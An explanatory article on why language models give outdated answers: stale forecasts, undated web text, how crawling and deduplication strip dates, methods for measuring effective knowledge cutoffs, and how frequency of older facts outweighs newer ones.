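# How stale forecasts and undated claims in training data distort a language model's picture of the present

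## What it means for a claim to be out of date

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of web pages, books, news articles and forum posts. People wrote that text over decades, and much of it reaches the model without a reliable date. Some of it predicts events that have since happened or failed to happen, and some describes officeholders, prices and products as current even though they have since changed. So when someone asks the model about the present, its answer may rest on a sentence that was right when it was written but is wrong now.

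Suppose a city announces in 2021 that it will build a bridge and open it in 2024. In 2023 the city postpones the opening to 2026, and the bridge opens that year. In December 2026, someone asks a language model whose training text ends in 2025 whether they can drive across the river. Every sentence about the bridge in the model's training text was written before the opening, and the older ones give the wrong year for it.

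### How a model learns from text, and why it has no clock

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it, by giving every possible next word a probability. In the book's example, after "so long and thanks for", "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. (Real models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the difference does not matter here.) In the training stage called pretraining, a program goes through real text position by position and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Nobody enters facts by hand, so a model that can finish "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" has learned the name as a by-product of prediction.

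The usual measure of success is perplexity, which expresses how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of N words it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(word | the words before it) )

where the sum runs over all N words. If a model gives each word in a passage a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing blindly among four words each time. Lower means that the model finds the text more expected. The exponent, without the exp, is the cross-entropy loss, and the two carry the same information. Developers take the number seriously: Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, writing as OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed it as a common yardstick for comparing companies' models and informing shared safety standards.

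That formula does not depend on whether the text is true. Suppose the training text contains the 2021 announcement "The bridge will open in 2024", but the bridge did not open that year. A model that gives "2024" a probability of 0.5 at that point has a loss of 0.69 on the word, while a model that gives it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. The first model scores better because the announcement did contain that year, which is what the loss is meant to measure. Pretraining therefore pushes a model to reproduce what people wrote at the time, including claims that later events overturned.

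At the end of pretraining the developer has a base model, which only continues text. It can still answer some questions, because web pages are full of questions followed by answers. Given a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species* and a marker that an answer should follow, it will give a high probability to "Charles" and then to "Darwin". To get a dependable assistant, developers train the base model further on example requests paired with suitable responses, hundreds of thousands of them by Jurafsky and Martin's account. This produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind that people use in a chatbot. Its manner of answering comes from this later stage, but its information about bridges still comes mostly from pretraining.

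The reported cutoff is the date a developer announces as the end of its text collection. A developer may announce two dates. Anthropic's *Models overview*, a documentation page for its Claude models, distinguishes a "training data cutoff", the end of the period from which the data come, from a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 these were July 2025 and January 2025. A version of the page from April 2026 lists one model whose two dates coincide and another whose dates are five months apart. Outside tests can also identify an effective cutoff, the date up to which a model's knowledge of a particular source is current.

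A language model's weights do not change after training. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, a prompt changes only the context and the temporary activity inside the network. A model running in December 2026 therefore has the same weights as on the day its developer finished it, and it has today's date only if someone supplies it as text. Companies usually do this in the system prompt, a block of instructions that their software places ahead of the user's words. The one in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains a placeholder that the software replaces with the current date and time. It tells the model to answer as "a highly informed individual in Jun 2026" would when talking to someone from that date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found that when the prompt gives no date, a model falls back on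 a present year that it absorbed from its training text.

### Four dates that are easy to confuse

Four dates matter when judging whether an answer about the bridge is right. The writing date is March 2021, when a reporter covers the announcement. The target date is 2024, the year the claim is about. The crawl date is 2025, when a program that collects web pages for an archive copies the article. The query date is December 2026, when the user asks.

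Researchers sometimes use one label for both the date a claim was written and the date it is about. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021), an early and influential paper on facts that go out of date, attaches a timestamp to each piece of text and defines it as either the time of writing or a time at which the assertion is valid. This does no harm for most of the paper's material, since "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for Real Madrid", written in 2012, is also about 2012, and the paper rounds all dates to whole years. But a forecast written in 2021 about 2024 has two different dates, and if it proved wrong, labeling it 2024 would put a false statement among that year's facts.

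The writing date matters most, because so many ordinary words depend on it. "Now", "recently", "the new bridge" and "next year" have no fixed meaning until the reader knows when the author wrote them. Computer scientists call the task of turning such phrases into calendar dates temporal tagging. The annotation rules in *A Semantic Parsing Framework for End-to-End Time Normalization* (2025) define "today", "yesterday" and "tomorrow" as the current, previous and following day relative to the document's creation time. *Multilingual Normalization of Temporal Expressions with Masked Language Models* (2022) gives the example of a document created on May 1, 2022, in which "yesterday" becomes April 30, 2022. Without such a date, a bare "May" gets a provisional value in which the month is 05 and the year is undefined, until a reference date or some other clue supplies the year.

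Verb tense also ties a claim to the time of writing, though less visibly. A sentence that begins "In 1960 there was" was written after 1960, and one that begins "In 2030 there will be" was written before 2030. Similarly, "the ferry is the only way across" has no time word, but its present tense refers to the time when the author wrote it.

Some relative time expressions don't depend on when the text was written. In a narrative, a phrase can refer to a date the text has already mentioned. *Normalization of Relative and Incomplete Temporal Expressions in Clinical Narratives* (2015) uses a hospital record in which a patient came off a ventilator "the next day", meaning the day after the last date mentioned, regardless of when the doctor wrote the record. Tense in reported speech can also be relative to a date in the text. Van Adrichem and colleagues give the example "In 2030, they said that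 in 2027 there were", where "were" is in the past relative to 2030. In both cases the text includes the date needed to interpret the expression. Problems arise when the only such date was the one at the top of the page.

In January 2023, before the postponement, a local newspaper prints "The bridge opens next year". In 2025 it prints the same sentence again. The sentence is wrong the first time, when it refers to 2024, but right the second time, when it refers to 2026. An undated claim is one whose writing date nobody can recover from the text in the training data. Without the mastheads, the two bridge sentences are identical and undated, so even a careful reader can't tell which year either one refers to.

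### When a statement holds

Temporal validity is the formal name for whether a statement is true at a particular time. Wenzel and Jatowt (2024), in *Temporal Validity Change Prediction*, define it for a statement s and a time t:

TV(s, t) = true if the information in s is valid at t, and false otherwise.

From this they derive how long a statement lasts, measured from the moment of writing to the latest time at which TV(s, t) is still true. "The ferry is the only way across", written in 2022, lasts until the bridge opens in 2026. Some statements never expire. "Japan lies in Asia" is true at every t, and Wenzel and Jatowt put statements wholly about the past in the same class. "In 2022 the ferry was the only way across" will be as true in 2050 as it is today. A writer can therefore keep a claim from going out of date by dating it and putting it in the past tense, but few people write that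 way about the present.

Parts of a single sentence can also go out of date at different times. In "The new bridge, 400 metres long, will open in 2024", the claim about the opening is now wrong, but the length may always be correct. A third of the Twitter posts that Wenzel and Jatowt sampled contained at least two pieces of time-bound information with different lifespans.

Wenzel and Jatowt treat a statement about the future as valid from the moment of writing until the event is over, so "I will take a shower at 8 p.m." still holds at 8:05. They also allow later news, such as a postponed appointment, to change that span. This approach suits personal plans in tweets, but for a public forecast it helps to ask separately whether the plan still stands and whether the prediction came true. The table does this for the bridge, using "unsettled" for a prediction whose outcome is not yet decided.

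| Sentence | Written in | End of 2021 | End of 2023 | End of 2025 (data end) | December 2026 (question) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The city plans to open the bridge in 2024." | 2021 | true | false | false | false |
| "The bridge will open in 2024." | 2021 | unsettled | unsettled | false | false |
| "The ferry is the only way across." | 2022 | true | true | true | false |
| "The bridge will open in 2026." | 2023 | unsettled | unsettled | unsettled | true |
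| "The bridge is open." | 2026 | false | false | false | true |

A yes-or-no definition works for a bridge, but it works less well when a reader knows the writing date and has to guess whether the statement still holds. *Chronocept* (Goel, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a probability that varies with the time since publication, on a curve that can peak late or fall unevenly. Its data are people's expectations about sentences that a language model made up, so the curves show how long a type of claim seems likely to last, not whether a particular claim did. The idea is still sound, because a reader has more reason to trust a four-year-old statement about a mountain than one about a construction site.

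### Outcomes inside the training data and outcomes beyond it

Both predictions about the bridge are resolved forecasts by December 2026, meaning their outcomes are settled by the query date. But they are very different cases for a model whose data end in 2025.

The forecast of a 2024 opening failed before the cutoff, so the training text can include the 2023 notice of postponement and articles from 2025 that describe the river as having no bridge. If the model still answers "2024", it did not use that evidence. The forecast of a 2026 opening came true after the cutoff, so no training text can report the opening, and improving how the model learns from its text would not help.

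A real case of the same kind arose in 2026, when Anthropic suspended access to two of its models on June 12 to comply with US export controls and restored it on July 1. Claude Opus 5 had been trained on data from before these events, so Anthropic described them in the model's system prompt. Willison (2026), who blogs about language models, quoted the passage, which states that "Claude knows about them only from this notice".

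Without such a notice, a model has to reason from what it has. Some guesses about the period after the cutoff are safe. Dhingra and colleagues point out that the capital of Alaska will probably be the same in twenty years, while the governor is nearly impossible to predict. Whether the bridge has opened is harder to predict than the capital but easier than the governor. Given the query date, a model could answer that the city planned to open the bridge in 2026, that the bridge may well be open by now, and that the user should check. Anthropic similarly instructs Claude to give its latest information, note that it may be outdated, and suggest a web search.

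The border between the two cases is not perfectly sharp. An event from April 2025 falls within the period covered by Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data but after the date of its reliable knowledge, so the data may include a few texts about the outcome, and the model may have learned little from them. Still, any measurement that pools forecasts from both sides of the training data cutoff mixes outcomes the model failed to learn with outcomes that were never in its training data.

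A model can answer a question about the bridge wrongly in three ways. It can treat a resolved prediction as still open ("The bridge is due to open in 2024"), treat a prediction as a report of what happened ("The bridge opened in 2024"), or treat a past state as current ("There is no bridge, so take the ferry"). A resolved forecast that the model misreads in either of the first two ways is called a stale forecast.

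These errors do not all have the same fix. Telling the model that it is December 2026 makes "due to open in 2024" obviously out of date, but the model might then make a different error and reason that the bridge must have opened because 2024 is over. Treating a prediction as a record of what happened can also produce a true sentence. A model that turns the 2023 forecast into "The bridge opened in 2026" is right, but it would have given the same answer if the city had postponed the opening again.

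## How text loses its date on the way into a training corpus

When the local newspaper reported the bridge plan in March 2021, its website printed the date under the headline. That date may well be gone by the time a language model trains on the article. To prepare the text for training, a series of programs copies it, strips it down, compares it with other text and splits it into pieces. None of these steps depends on when the reporter wrote the article.

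### Publication and later edits

A news site can print the date for readers, put it in the web address (as in "/2021/03/15/"), or include it in the page's code, either in HTML tags or in a block of structured data called JSON-LD, but none of these is required. *Twenty-Five Shades of Greycite* (2013) reports that a tool for building references from web addresses could find a date for about 33% of the addresses in its collection, which was not a representative sample. Some dates appeared only in the sites' news feeds, which are short-lived.

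Professional news keeps its dates more often. Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks*, collected 7,553 web addresses that a search engine returned for questions about the war between Iran and the United States. Of these, 966 (12.8%) had no publication time. Another 3,043 had a time of exactly midnight, which suggests that the site gave only a day, but a day is enough to tell a 2021 claim from a 2023 one.

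It is harder to find out how many of the recovered dates are correct. In *ReGKG-2025*, Klimin (2026) filled a gap of about two and a half weeks in a public news database with 281,620 articles from web archives. JSON-LD supplied 62% of the publication dates and other HTML metadata 20%. Another 14% came from the extraction program's fallback rules, which gave only the day, not the time. These shares do not show how often a page has a date, because Klimin kept only articles with a date inside the gap. In 2.9% of cases, the archive had captured the page before its recorded publication time, so either the extracted date was wrong or the page had changed. This check would miss other kinds of error, and Klimin did not check the dates against an independent source. He compared them with dates in the web addresses but did not treat agreement as confirmation, since the extraction program may have taken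 its date from the address.

Even a correct publication date may not apply to all the text on a page. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo and restricted the results to January through September 2024. One result was dated January 14, 2024, but highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced that October. Sites often update a page without changing its date, and sidebars, advertisements and comments also add later text. If the newspaper in 2023 adds a line about the postponement to its 2021 bridge article, the page contains claims from both years but displays only one date.

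### What the crawler records

A crawler is a program that follows links and stores a copy of each page it reaches. Much training text comes from Common Crawl, a free public archive that has collected more than 100 billion pages since 2008. For each page, the archive stores the server's full response and when it was captured.

The capture time is precise, but it records when a crawler fetched the page, and *It's All About The Cards* (2021), a study of archived news pages, warns against taking it for the publication date. The two dates can be close. *Carbon Dating The Web* (2013) used a search engine's crawl date to estimate a page's age, on the grounds that search engines discover new pages quickly. Among articles in Klimin's collection with a publication time exact to the minute, the median delay before capture was 1.2 hours in Common Crawl and 5.7 hours in the Wayback Machine, another public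 archive. But those were recent news articles. If a page was online for ten years before a crawler found it, the capture time shows only the latest date it could have been written.

Web servers can also send a "Last-Modified" header giving the time a page last changed, but it is often missing or nearly identical to the crawl time. Thompson (2024), in *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*, found one in about 17% of successful responses. He compared 7.4 million of these headers, from pages crawled on two days in September 2023, with the crawl times. The two were identical in 53% of cases and within three seconds of each other in 70%, probably because many servers assemble pages on request and stamp them with the current time. If those proportions hold generally, only about one page in twenty has a header that adds any information to the crawl date.

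### Extraction, duplicates and mixing

In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) documented the next steps in unusual detail. They built a dataset from 26 crawls of the German Academic Web, an archive of German university websites, covering October 2012 to June 2025.

Their extraction program reduces each web page to plain text, dropping reader comments and the page's code, along with any date in its metadata. The only dates left are those the author wrote in the article itself. The program also discards texts of 300 characters or fewer. Failed extraction and this length rule together removed 58% of the 1.88 billion captured web pages. A length rule like this can discard a two-line notice that a bridge's opening has moved to 2026 but keep the long article that gave the date as 2024.

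Next, a program removes duplicates by computing a fingerprint of each text and keeping one copy per fingerprint. This cut Idahl and colleagues' 786 million extracted pages to 111 million. Of those, 32% had appeared in at least two crawls, and 44,859 had appeared in all 26. A text found in all 26 crawls has at least 26 crawl dates spread over almost thirteen years, so if developers keep one copy with one date, how old the text appears depends on which copy they keep. Idahl and colleagues avoided this problem by listing every capture in a separate index.

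Exact matching also keeps both versions of an edited page, because changing a single character produces a different fingerprint. The 2021 bridge page and its 2023 revision would enter the dataset as separate documents that differ in little besides the year of the opening.

The developer then mixes the web text with other collections and decides how often to repeat each one. The Pile, an open training set from 2020, contains three copies of a Wikipedia snapshot from March of that year. Finally, a program typically shuffles the documents, joins them end to end and cuts the result into sequences of fixed length. Most web pages are short (the median in RefinedGAW is 337 tokens) and usually fit into one sequence, possibly next to an unrelated page from another decade. Long documents are split across several sequences, and a date on the title page would appear only in the first. A quarter of RefinedGAW's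 tokens are in documents of at least 131,072 tokens, each of which would fill at least sixteen sequences of 8,192 tokens.

Unless the developer writes the date into the text or keeps it in a record alongside, nothing in this process preserves it.

### Why a new crawl contains so much old text

A crawler copies whatever is online when it visits, so a crawl from 2025 consists largely of pages that people wrote earlier and never took down.

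Idahl and colleagues divided the text of each German crawl into text "first observed" in that crawl and text that an earlier crawl had already captured. Among web pages, the first-observed share of tokens fell from 92.4% in February 2013 to 40.5% in June 2025. Among PDF files, it fell from 49.4% to 8.3%.

Text that is "first observed" in a crawl may be old. Lecture notes from 1998 that the crawler first reaches in 2025 count as first observed in 2025, and many such finds are possible because a single crawl reaches only about half of the pages it could. An old page with one altered word also counts, since the comparison requires identical text. Both effects make the crawl look newer than it is, so the 40.5% is best read as an upper limit on the share of newly written text in the June 2025 crawl, and the other 59.5% as a lower limit on the share that was already in circulation.

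The drop from 92.4% to 40.5% does not measure how fast the web is aging. Every document in the first crawl of a series counts as first observed, and that share tends to fall as the record of earlier crawls grows, even if universities keep publishing at the same rate. Changes in the crawler's coverage also affect it. University sites may keep documents longer than shops or newspapers do.

Some old pages stay online for years. In August 2026, Idahl and colleagues tried to re-download a sample of their records from the live web. They estimate that 19% of the pages from the February 2013 crawl were still available, compared with 75% of those from June 2025. A page that survives for thirteen years gets a new crawl date every time a crawler visits.

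Copying adds to the stock of outdated text, which turned out to matter a great deal for language models. Many websites republish Wikipedia articles, for example, and a copy from 2016 may stay unchanged while editors revise the original thousands of times.

### Finding a model's date from its perplexity

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone et al., 2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" and a way to measure it without seeing the training data. The method shows a model many dated versions of the same documents, such as Wikipedia articles, and checks which version the model predicts best.

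1. Take 5,000 of the most edited articles and download each one as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. Compute the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version.
3. For each month m, discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values and average the rest. Call the result p(m).
4. Rescale the averages to run from 0 to 1: r(m) = (p(m) − min p) / (max p − min p).
5. Take the month in which r(m) is 0 as the effective cutoff.

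The rescaling makes it possible to compare the curves of different models, whose raw perplexities are not comparable, and it does not move the minimum. The curve is often nearly flat around the minimum, so Cheng and colleagues advise reading the result as a spread of dates. The method gave consistent answers with as few as 100 articles but became unsteady at 50.

Three models trained only on the Pile, including Pythia, had their lowest perplexity on versions of Wikipedia articles from March 2020, the month of the Wikipedia snapshot in that training set. RedPajama, a later open model, had its lowest perplexity on versions from mid-2019, even though its training data included a Wikipedia snapshot from March 2023.

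To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly four trillion tokens of public training data for text resembling the 5,000 articles and matched each result to the closest monthly version. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023. The data included the official snapshot, but older copies from web crawls outnumbered the documents in it.

"Dated Data" identifies two reasons a model's effective cutoff can be earlier than its stated one: new crawls contain old text, and the removal of duplicates misses near-copies. C4, a widely used dataset, was supposed to have every repeated run of three sentences deleted, but it contains two documents that differ only in spacing. Another dataset, RefinedWeb, excludes Wikipedia's own site, yet a model trained only on RefinedWeb still had an effective cutoff for Wikipedia of around January 2020, because other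 sites had republished the articles.

More thorough cleaning does not necessarily help. A second version of Pythia was trained on the Pile after duplicates were removed. This eliminated the deliberate extra copies of the 2020 snapshot, which gave the old copies from web crawls more weight and moved the model's effective cutoff earlier. The cutoff depends on the balance between old and new versions, and careless cleaning can shift that balance toward the old ones.

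These results date from 2024, and the models tested are now old. Van Adrichem and colleagues have since repeated the test on five more models to compare the results with their own estimates from verb tense. The test requires a model's word probabilities, and confirming the explanation requires its training data. *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), an article from Ai2, the laboratory that makes the open model OLMo, notes that the researchers could verify their findings for OLMo but not for the closed models they also tried.

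The method also measures only familiarity with wording. RedPajama's minimum in 2019 means that the wording of 2019 versions of Wikipedia is most familiar to it. The model may still have learned about 2022, and it won't necessarily give the 2019 answer when the two conflict.

### Asking models about dated events

Another approach works on any model that answers questions. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from about 80,000 news items published between 2021 and 2025, then selected 1,713 usable ones by hand. The questions are about facts that nobody could have known before the news reported them, such as the date of an actor's death. A language model also scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed closely with those of two human raters.

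A statistical procedure searches the scores, sorted by event date, for sudden drops. It chooses the break points that make the scores within each stretch as uniform as possible, with a penalty for each additional break to avoid fitting noise. The table compares some of the results with the date each developer states and the date the model gives when asked.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured breaks |
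|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0125) | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | mid-2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
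| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |

The developer's date fits GPT-4o and Grok-4 well. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, drops off most of a year before the developer's date. Claude Sonnet 4 averages 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterward.

At least eleven models from nine companies have their first break in the same two weeks of February 2023. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such intermediate drops may reflect separate phases of training, which is possible, but it seems unlikely that so many developers finished a phase together. A change in the difficulty of the questions, or in the web data that all these companies use, would explain the coincidence more simply. The final breaks differ from model to model and are better evidence of when each model's knowledge ends.

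Refusals also make the final breaks harder to interpret. Developers can train a model to decline questions about events after its official cutoff, even if its training data covers them. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 95% of the questions after its last break, so a low score there could reflect either a lack of knowledge or training to refuse. GPT-OSS-120B refused only 32% and got most of the rest wrong.

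A model can also have different effective cutoffs for different subjects, and none of them need match the official date. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on 2,226 US financial facts, including monthly inflation, share prices and interest-rate decisions. They excluded numerical questions that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value, so that guesses would not count as knowledge. They set a model's cutoff at the last quarter in which its accuracy stayed above the midpoint between chance and its accuracy for 2015 to 2020. This put Llama 3.3 70B's cutoff in mid-2021. Pęzik and colleagues' news test put it in September 2023, and the developer's date is December 2023. On average, ten outlets had reported each story in the news test, whereas the exact price of one share at the end of one month probably appears in far fewer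 texts.

The newest work reports two dates instead of one. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) asks 200 multiple-choice questions about each month's financial news from January 2023 to September 2026. It fits a curve with a high plateau, a sloping decline and a low plateau, and reports the months in which the decline starts and reaches the bottom. The method locates the end more precisely for some models than for others. But the dates also apply to other tasks. For two of the models, recall of company earnings was significantly worse after the measured decline.

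### Why the last months are thin

The amount of text about events should decline gradually toward the end of the data, because text about an event accumulates over years. When a bridge opens, the local press covers it that week. Traffic statistics, an encyclopedia entry, travel guides and passing mentions in other articles appear over the following years. If the data end in July 2025, they contain one month of text about an event from June 2025, but three years of text about an event from June 2022.

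Crawling makes the difference larger. Every later crawl can find a page from 2022 that stays online, but a page from the final weeks may get only one chance. Suppose each crawl independently reaches half of all pages, the share reached in the German archive. A page then has a 50% chance of inclusion after one crawl and a 94% chance after four (1 − 0.5⁴). Real crawls are not independent, because they tend to revisit the same well-linked pages, but older pages are still more likely to be included.

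This is presumably why Anthropic's "reliable knowledge cutoff" can fall months before the end of a model's training data. If a developer gives only the end date of the training data, the date is accurate, but users may wrongly assume that the model knows everything up to then.

### Why stated cutoffs miss in both directions

Thin coverage and old copies make a model's knowledge end earlier than the stated date. Knowledge can also extend past that date. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores did not reach their final low until April 2022, seven months after its official cutoff. *Re-Search* (2026), a study of how models generate research ideas, notes that DeepSeek's public summary says it collected some of the data for V4-Flash no later than about May 2025, while a behavioral audit by Jia (2026) puts the model's effective cutoff at July 2025.

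Paleka and colleagues offer one explanation for why a model may know about events after its stated cutoff: the cutoff may cover only pretraining, while the examples and user ratings that developers use afterward are more recent and can reveal later events. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, for example, has an official cutoff of October 2023 and normally denies knowing when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. They do not count this as proof, because in October the press was already discussing a November visit and the model could have guessed.

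Sometimes the stated date itself is unclear. For GPT-OSS-120B, Pęzik and colleagues give July 2024 and *Re-Search* gives June 2024, both citing OpenAI. AI21 has published two dates, about five months apart, for its Jamba Large 1.7 model. Other developers publish none. Asking a model for its date is unreliable, as the table's third column shows, and so is asking whether it knows a particular fact. In Qian and colleagues' test, GPT-5 answered 76% of the controlled questions correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the values.

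In some tests, though, the official cutoff date is a good guide to where a model's knowledge ends. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) had models forecast the outcomes of questions from a public forecasting site, including some that had resolved before the models' cutoffs, and scored them by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. On this scale 0 is perfect and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The models averaged 0.11 on questions from before their cutoffs and 0.24 on later ones, while human forecasters scored about the same on both sets. GPT-5.1's error jumped at September 2024 and DeepSeek-V3.2's at January 2025, the cutoffs the study had assigned them. Questions on forecasting sites tend to concern prominent events, which may be why error still rose sharply at the cutoff even though training data covers the last months before it thinly.

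Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a few months' margin after a model's stated cutoff, or using its release date instead, for anyone who must be certain that the model has not seen an outcome. The weights cannot contain information from after the release, though a system prompt can.

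## Why an outdated answer can win over a newer one the model also learned

The city with the bridge had one mayor from January 2016 to December 2024. Her successor took office in January 2025, and the model's training text ends in December 2025. Suppose the text includes 1,000 documents that name whoever was mayor when they were written, 100 from each of the ten years. Then 900 name the former mayor and 100 name her successor. If a user asks "Who is the mayor?" without giving a date, the model will probably name the former mayor.

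### The answer as a mixture of years

Call p the probability that the model gives to the former mayor's name, and leave the rest to the successor's. Averaged over the 1,000 documents, the loss is

L(p) = −0.9 × ln p − 0.1 × ln(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = 0.9, so the model that scores best is the one that reproduces the proportions in its text.

Splitting the documents by the year t in which their authors wrote them gives a more general formula:

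P(answer | question) = Σ P(t | question) × P(answer | question, t)

The sum runs over all years t. P(t | question), the weight of a year, is the probability that a text containing this question dates from that year. P(answer | question, t) is the probability of the answer in text from that year. In the example, every year has a weight of 0.1. The former mayor's name has a probability of 1 in nine of the years and 0 in 2025, so the sum is 9 × 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The formula is the law of total probability, and it describes what an ideal predictor of undated text would output. It doesn't imply that a model works through the years one by one.

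If the model always picks the most probable word, it will name the former mayor every time, even though the former mayor has only 90% of the documents. At 100 documents a year, the successor would need nine years in office to have as many. Training data is also thin for the last months it covers, so 2025 would probably have fewer documents than the other years. If it had only 40, the former mayor's share would rise to 96%.

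Adding "in 2025" to the question puts all the weight on that year, which raises the successor's probability to 1 without the model learning anything new. Other wording can shift the weights partly. For example, a question that mentions the bridge's postponement is unlikely to come from a text written before 2023, so the years before 2023 get less weight.

### How far frequency explains the answers

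Real models are more likely to recall facts that appear often in their training data. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that this relationship was strong in OLMo, beginning early in pretraining. In *NanoKnow* (2026), the open model nanochat was more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers were frequent in its training documents as on questions whose answers were rare.

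Those are correlations, and frequent facts may be easier for other reasons. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) varied frequency directly by continuing the training of several models on 4,000 sentences linking people to institutions, with some links appearing more often than others. In all nine runs, the model shifted toward the more frequent link. But the average effect was about ten times as large in a Ministral model (0.53) as in a Llama model (0.05). The effects would have been about the same if both models had simply reproduced the frequencies in their text.

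The training loss doesn't depend on whether an answer is true, so a right and a wrong answer that appear equally often should end up equally probable. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, using small models trained from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the correct ones received 43.5% to 48.8% of the probability, or 46.7% to 49.3% when both solutions had the same length, compared with the 50% the formula predicts. When the errors were random, the correct solution's share reached 59% in a model with 86 million weights. An outdated officeholder is more like the consistent error, since many pages repeat the same name. However, another consistent rule left the correct solution slightly ahead, so consistency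 is not the whole explanation, and results from mathematics may not apply to facts about officeholders.

The number of documents supporting each answer is not the only factor. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, found that when training texts conflict, models favor formal writing with few spelling mistakes. A hundred edited news articles about the successor might therefore outweigh several hundred forum posts about her predecessor. The date a document was written can also differ from the date it describes. A 2025 article about the city's response to the pandemic would correctly name the former mayor.

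Medicine provides some direct evidence of the imbalance in frequency that the formula requires. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, searched OLMo's training data for the titles of 16,501 research reviews from Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence and updates its verdicts. Titles of older reviews appeared more often, and the frequency fell almost steadily with each later publication year.

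The models' answers are weaker evidence. On 512 questions where Cochrane had changed its verdict, eight models gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time, but a model guessing at random among the three possible verdicts would give it about 33% of the time.

### LLaMA 2 and the year 2019

In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) ran a large early test of which year's facts a model uses by default. They took tables with dated rows from Wikipedia, had GPT-4 write questions about them, and kept 20,148 questions that each had at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. In a manual check of 200 questions and their answers, 92.5% were sound. The questions gave no date, so the researchers could compare each response with the correct answer for every year and see which year it matched best. They scored each match with F1, which measures word overlap between the response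 and the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

LLaMA 2, a model from Meta with a cutoff of September 2022, matched the answers for 2019 best. Its largest version, with 70 billion weights, scored 17.2 against the answers for 2022, and 55.9 when the researchers compared each response with whichever year's answer fit it best. The second scoring method is lenient, because any year's answer counted and the questions had more than fifteen different answers on average. Still, the gap suggests that many of the model's wrong answers were correct in earlier years.

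Zhao and colleagues then tried to make the model answer as of 2022. Adding "as of year 2022, the answer is" and five worked examples to the prompt raised the 2022 score from 17.2 to 27.4. Fine-tuning, or further training, on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers raised it to 27.9, a relative gain of 62%. Neither these examples nor the test questions mentioned a year. The researchers chose questions the model could already answer correctly at least some of the time, hoping to change which facts it used without teaching it new ones.

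Several checks suggest that they succeeded:

- The training and test questions came from different Wikipedia pages, and test questions that resembled the training questions improved no more than others.
- The score against the best-fitting year barely moved, from 55.9 to 55.4. The model gave about as many once-correct answers as before, but more of them were correct for 2022.
- Fine-tuning on answers from random years did not move the model toward the present, so practice with the question format can't explain the gain.

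Fine-tuning changed the weights of the years in the formula. It could also move the model toward an earlier year. Fine-tuning on answers from 2010 multiplied the model's score for that year by 2.8. Of the years tested, 2019 was the easiest to move the model to, which the researchers attributed to limited coverage of the newest facts.

LLaMA 2 came out in 2023, so its three-year lag is weak evidence about current models, but the same pattern appears in later ones. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked two OLMo 2 models, whose training data end in December 2023, about 18 recurring subjects such as Nobel laureates and Olympic host cities. The base models gave the current answer 4% of the time and a real but older one 81%, even though every question asked for the "most recent" one. After instruction tuning, the models declined to answer 54% of the questions.

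### When the newer fact is there but loses

An outdated answer does not reveal whether the newer fact is missing from the weights or is there but outweighed. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tried to separate the two. They define "parametric temporal conflict" ("parametric" because the facts are in the model's parameters, another word for weights) by two conditions on a question q with an older and a newer answer:

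1. P(old | q) > P(new | q)
2. P(new | q, date) ≫ P(old | q, date)

In a conflict, the model favors the older answer when the question has no date and the newer one when it does. The researchers scored each name by its average log-probability per token, so that long names weren't penalized for their length. They counted any lead for the newer name on the dated question as favoring it. A case counted toward the main conflict rate only if the model, given the date, also assigned the newer name a probability of at least about 5% per token.

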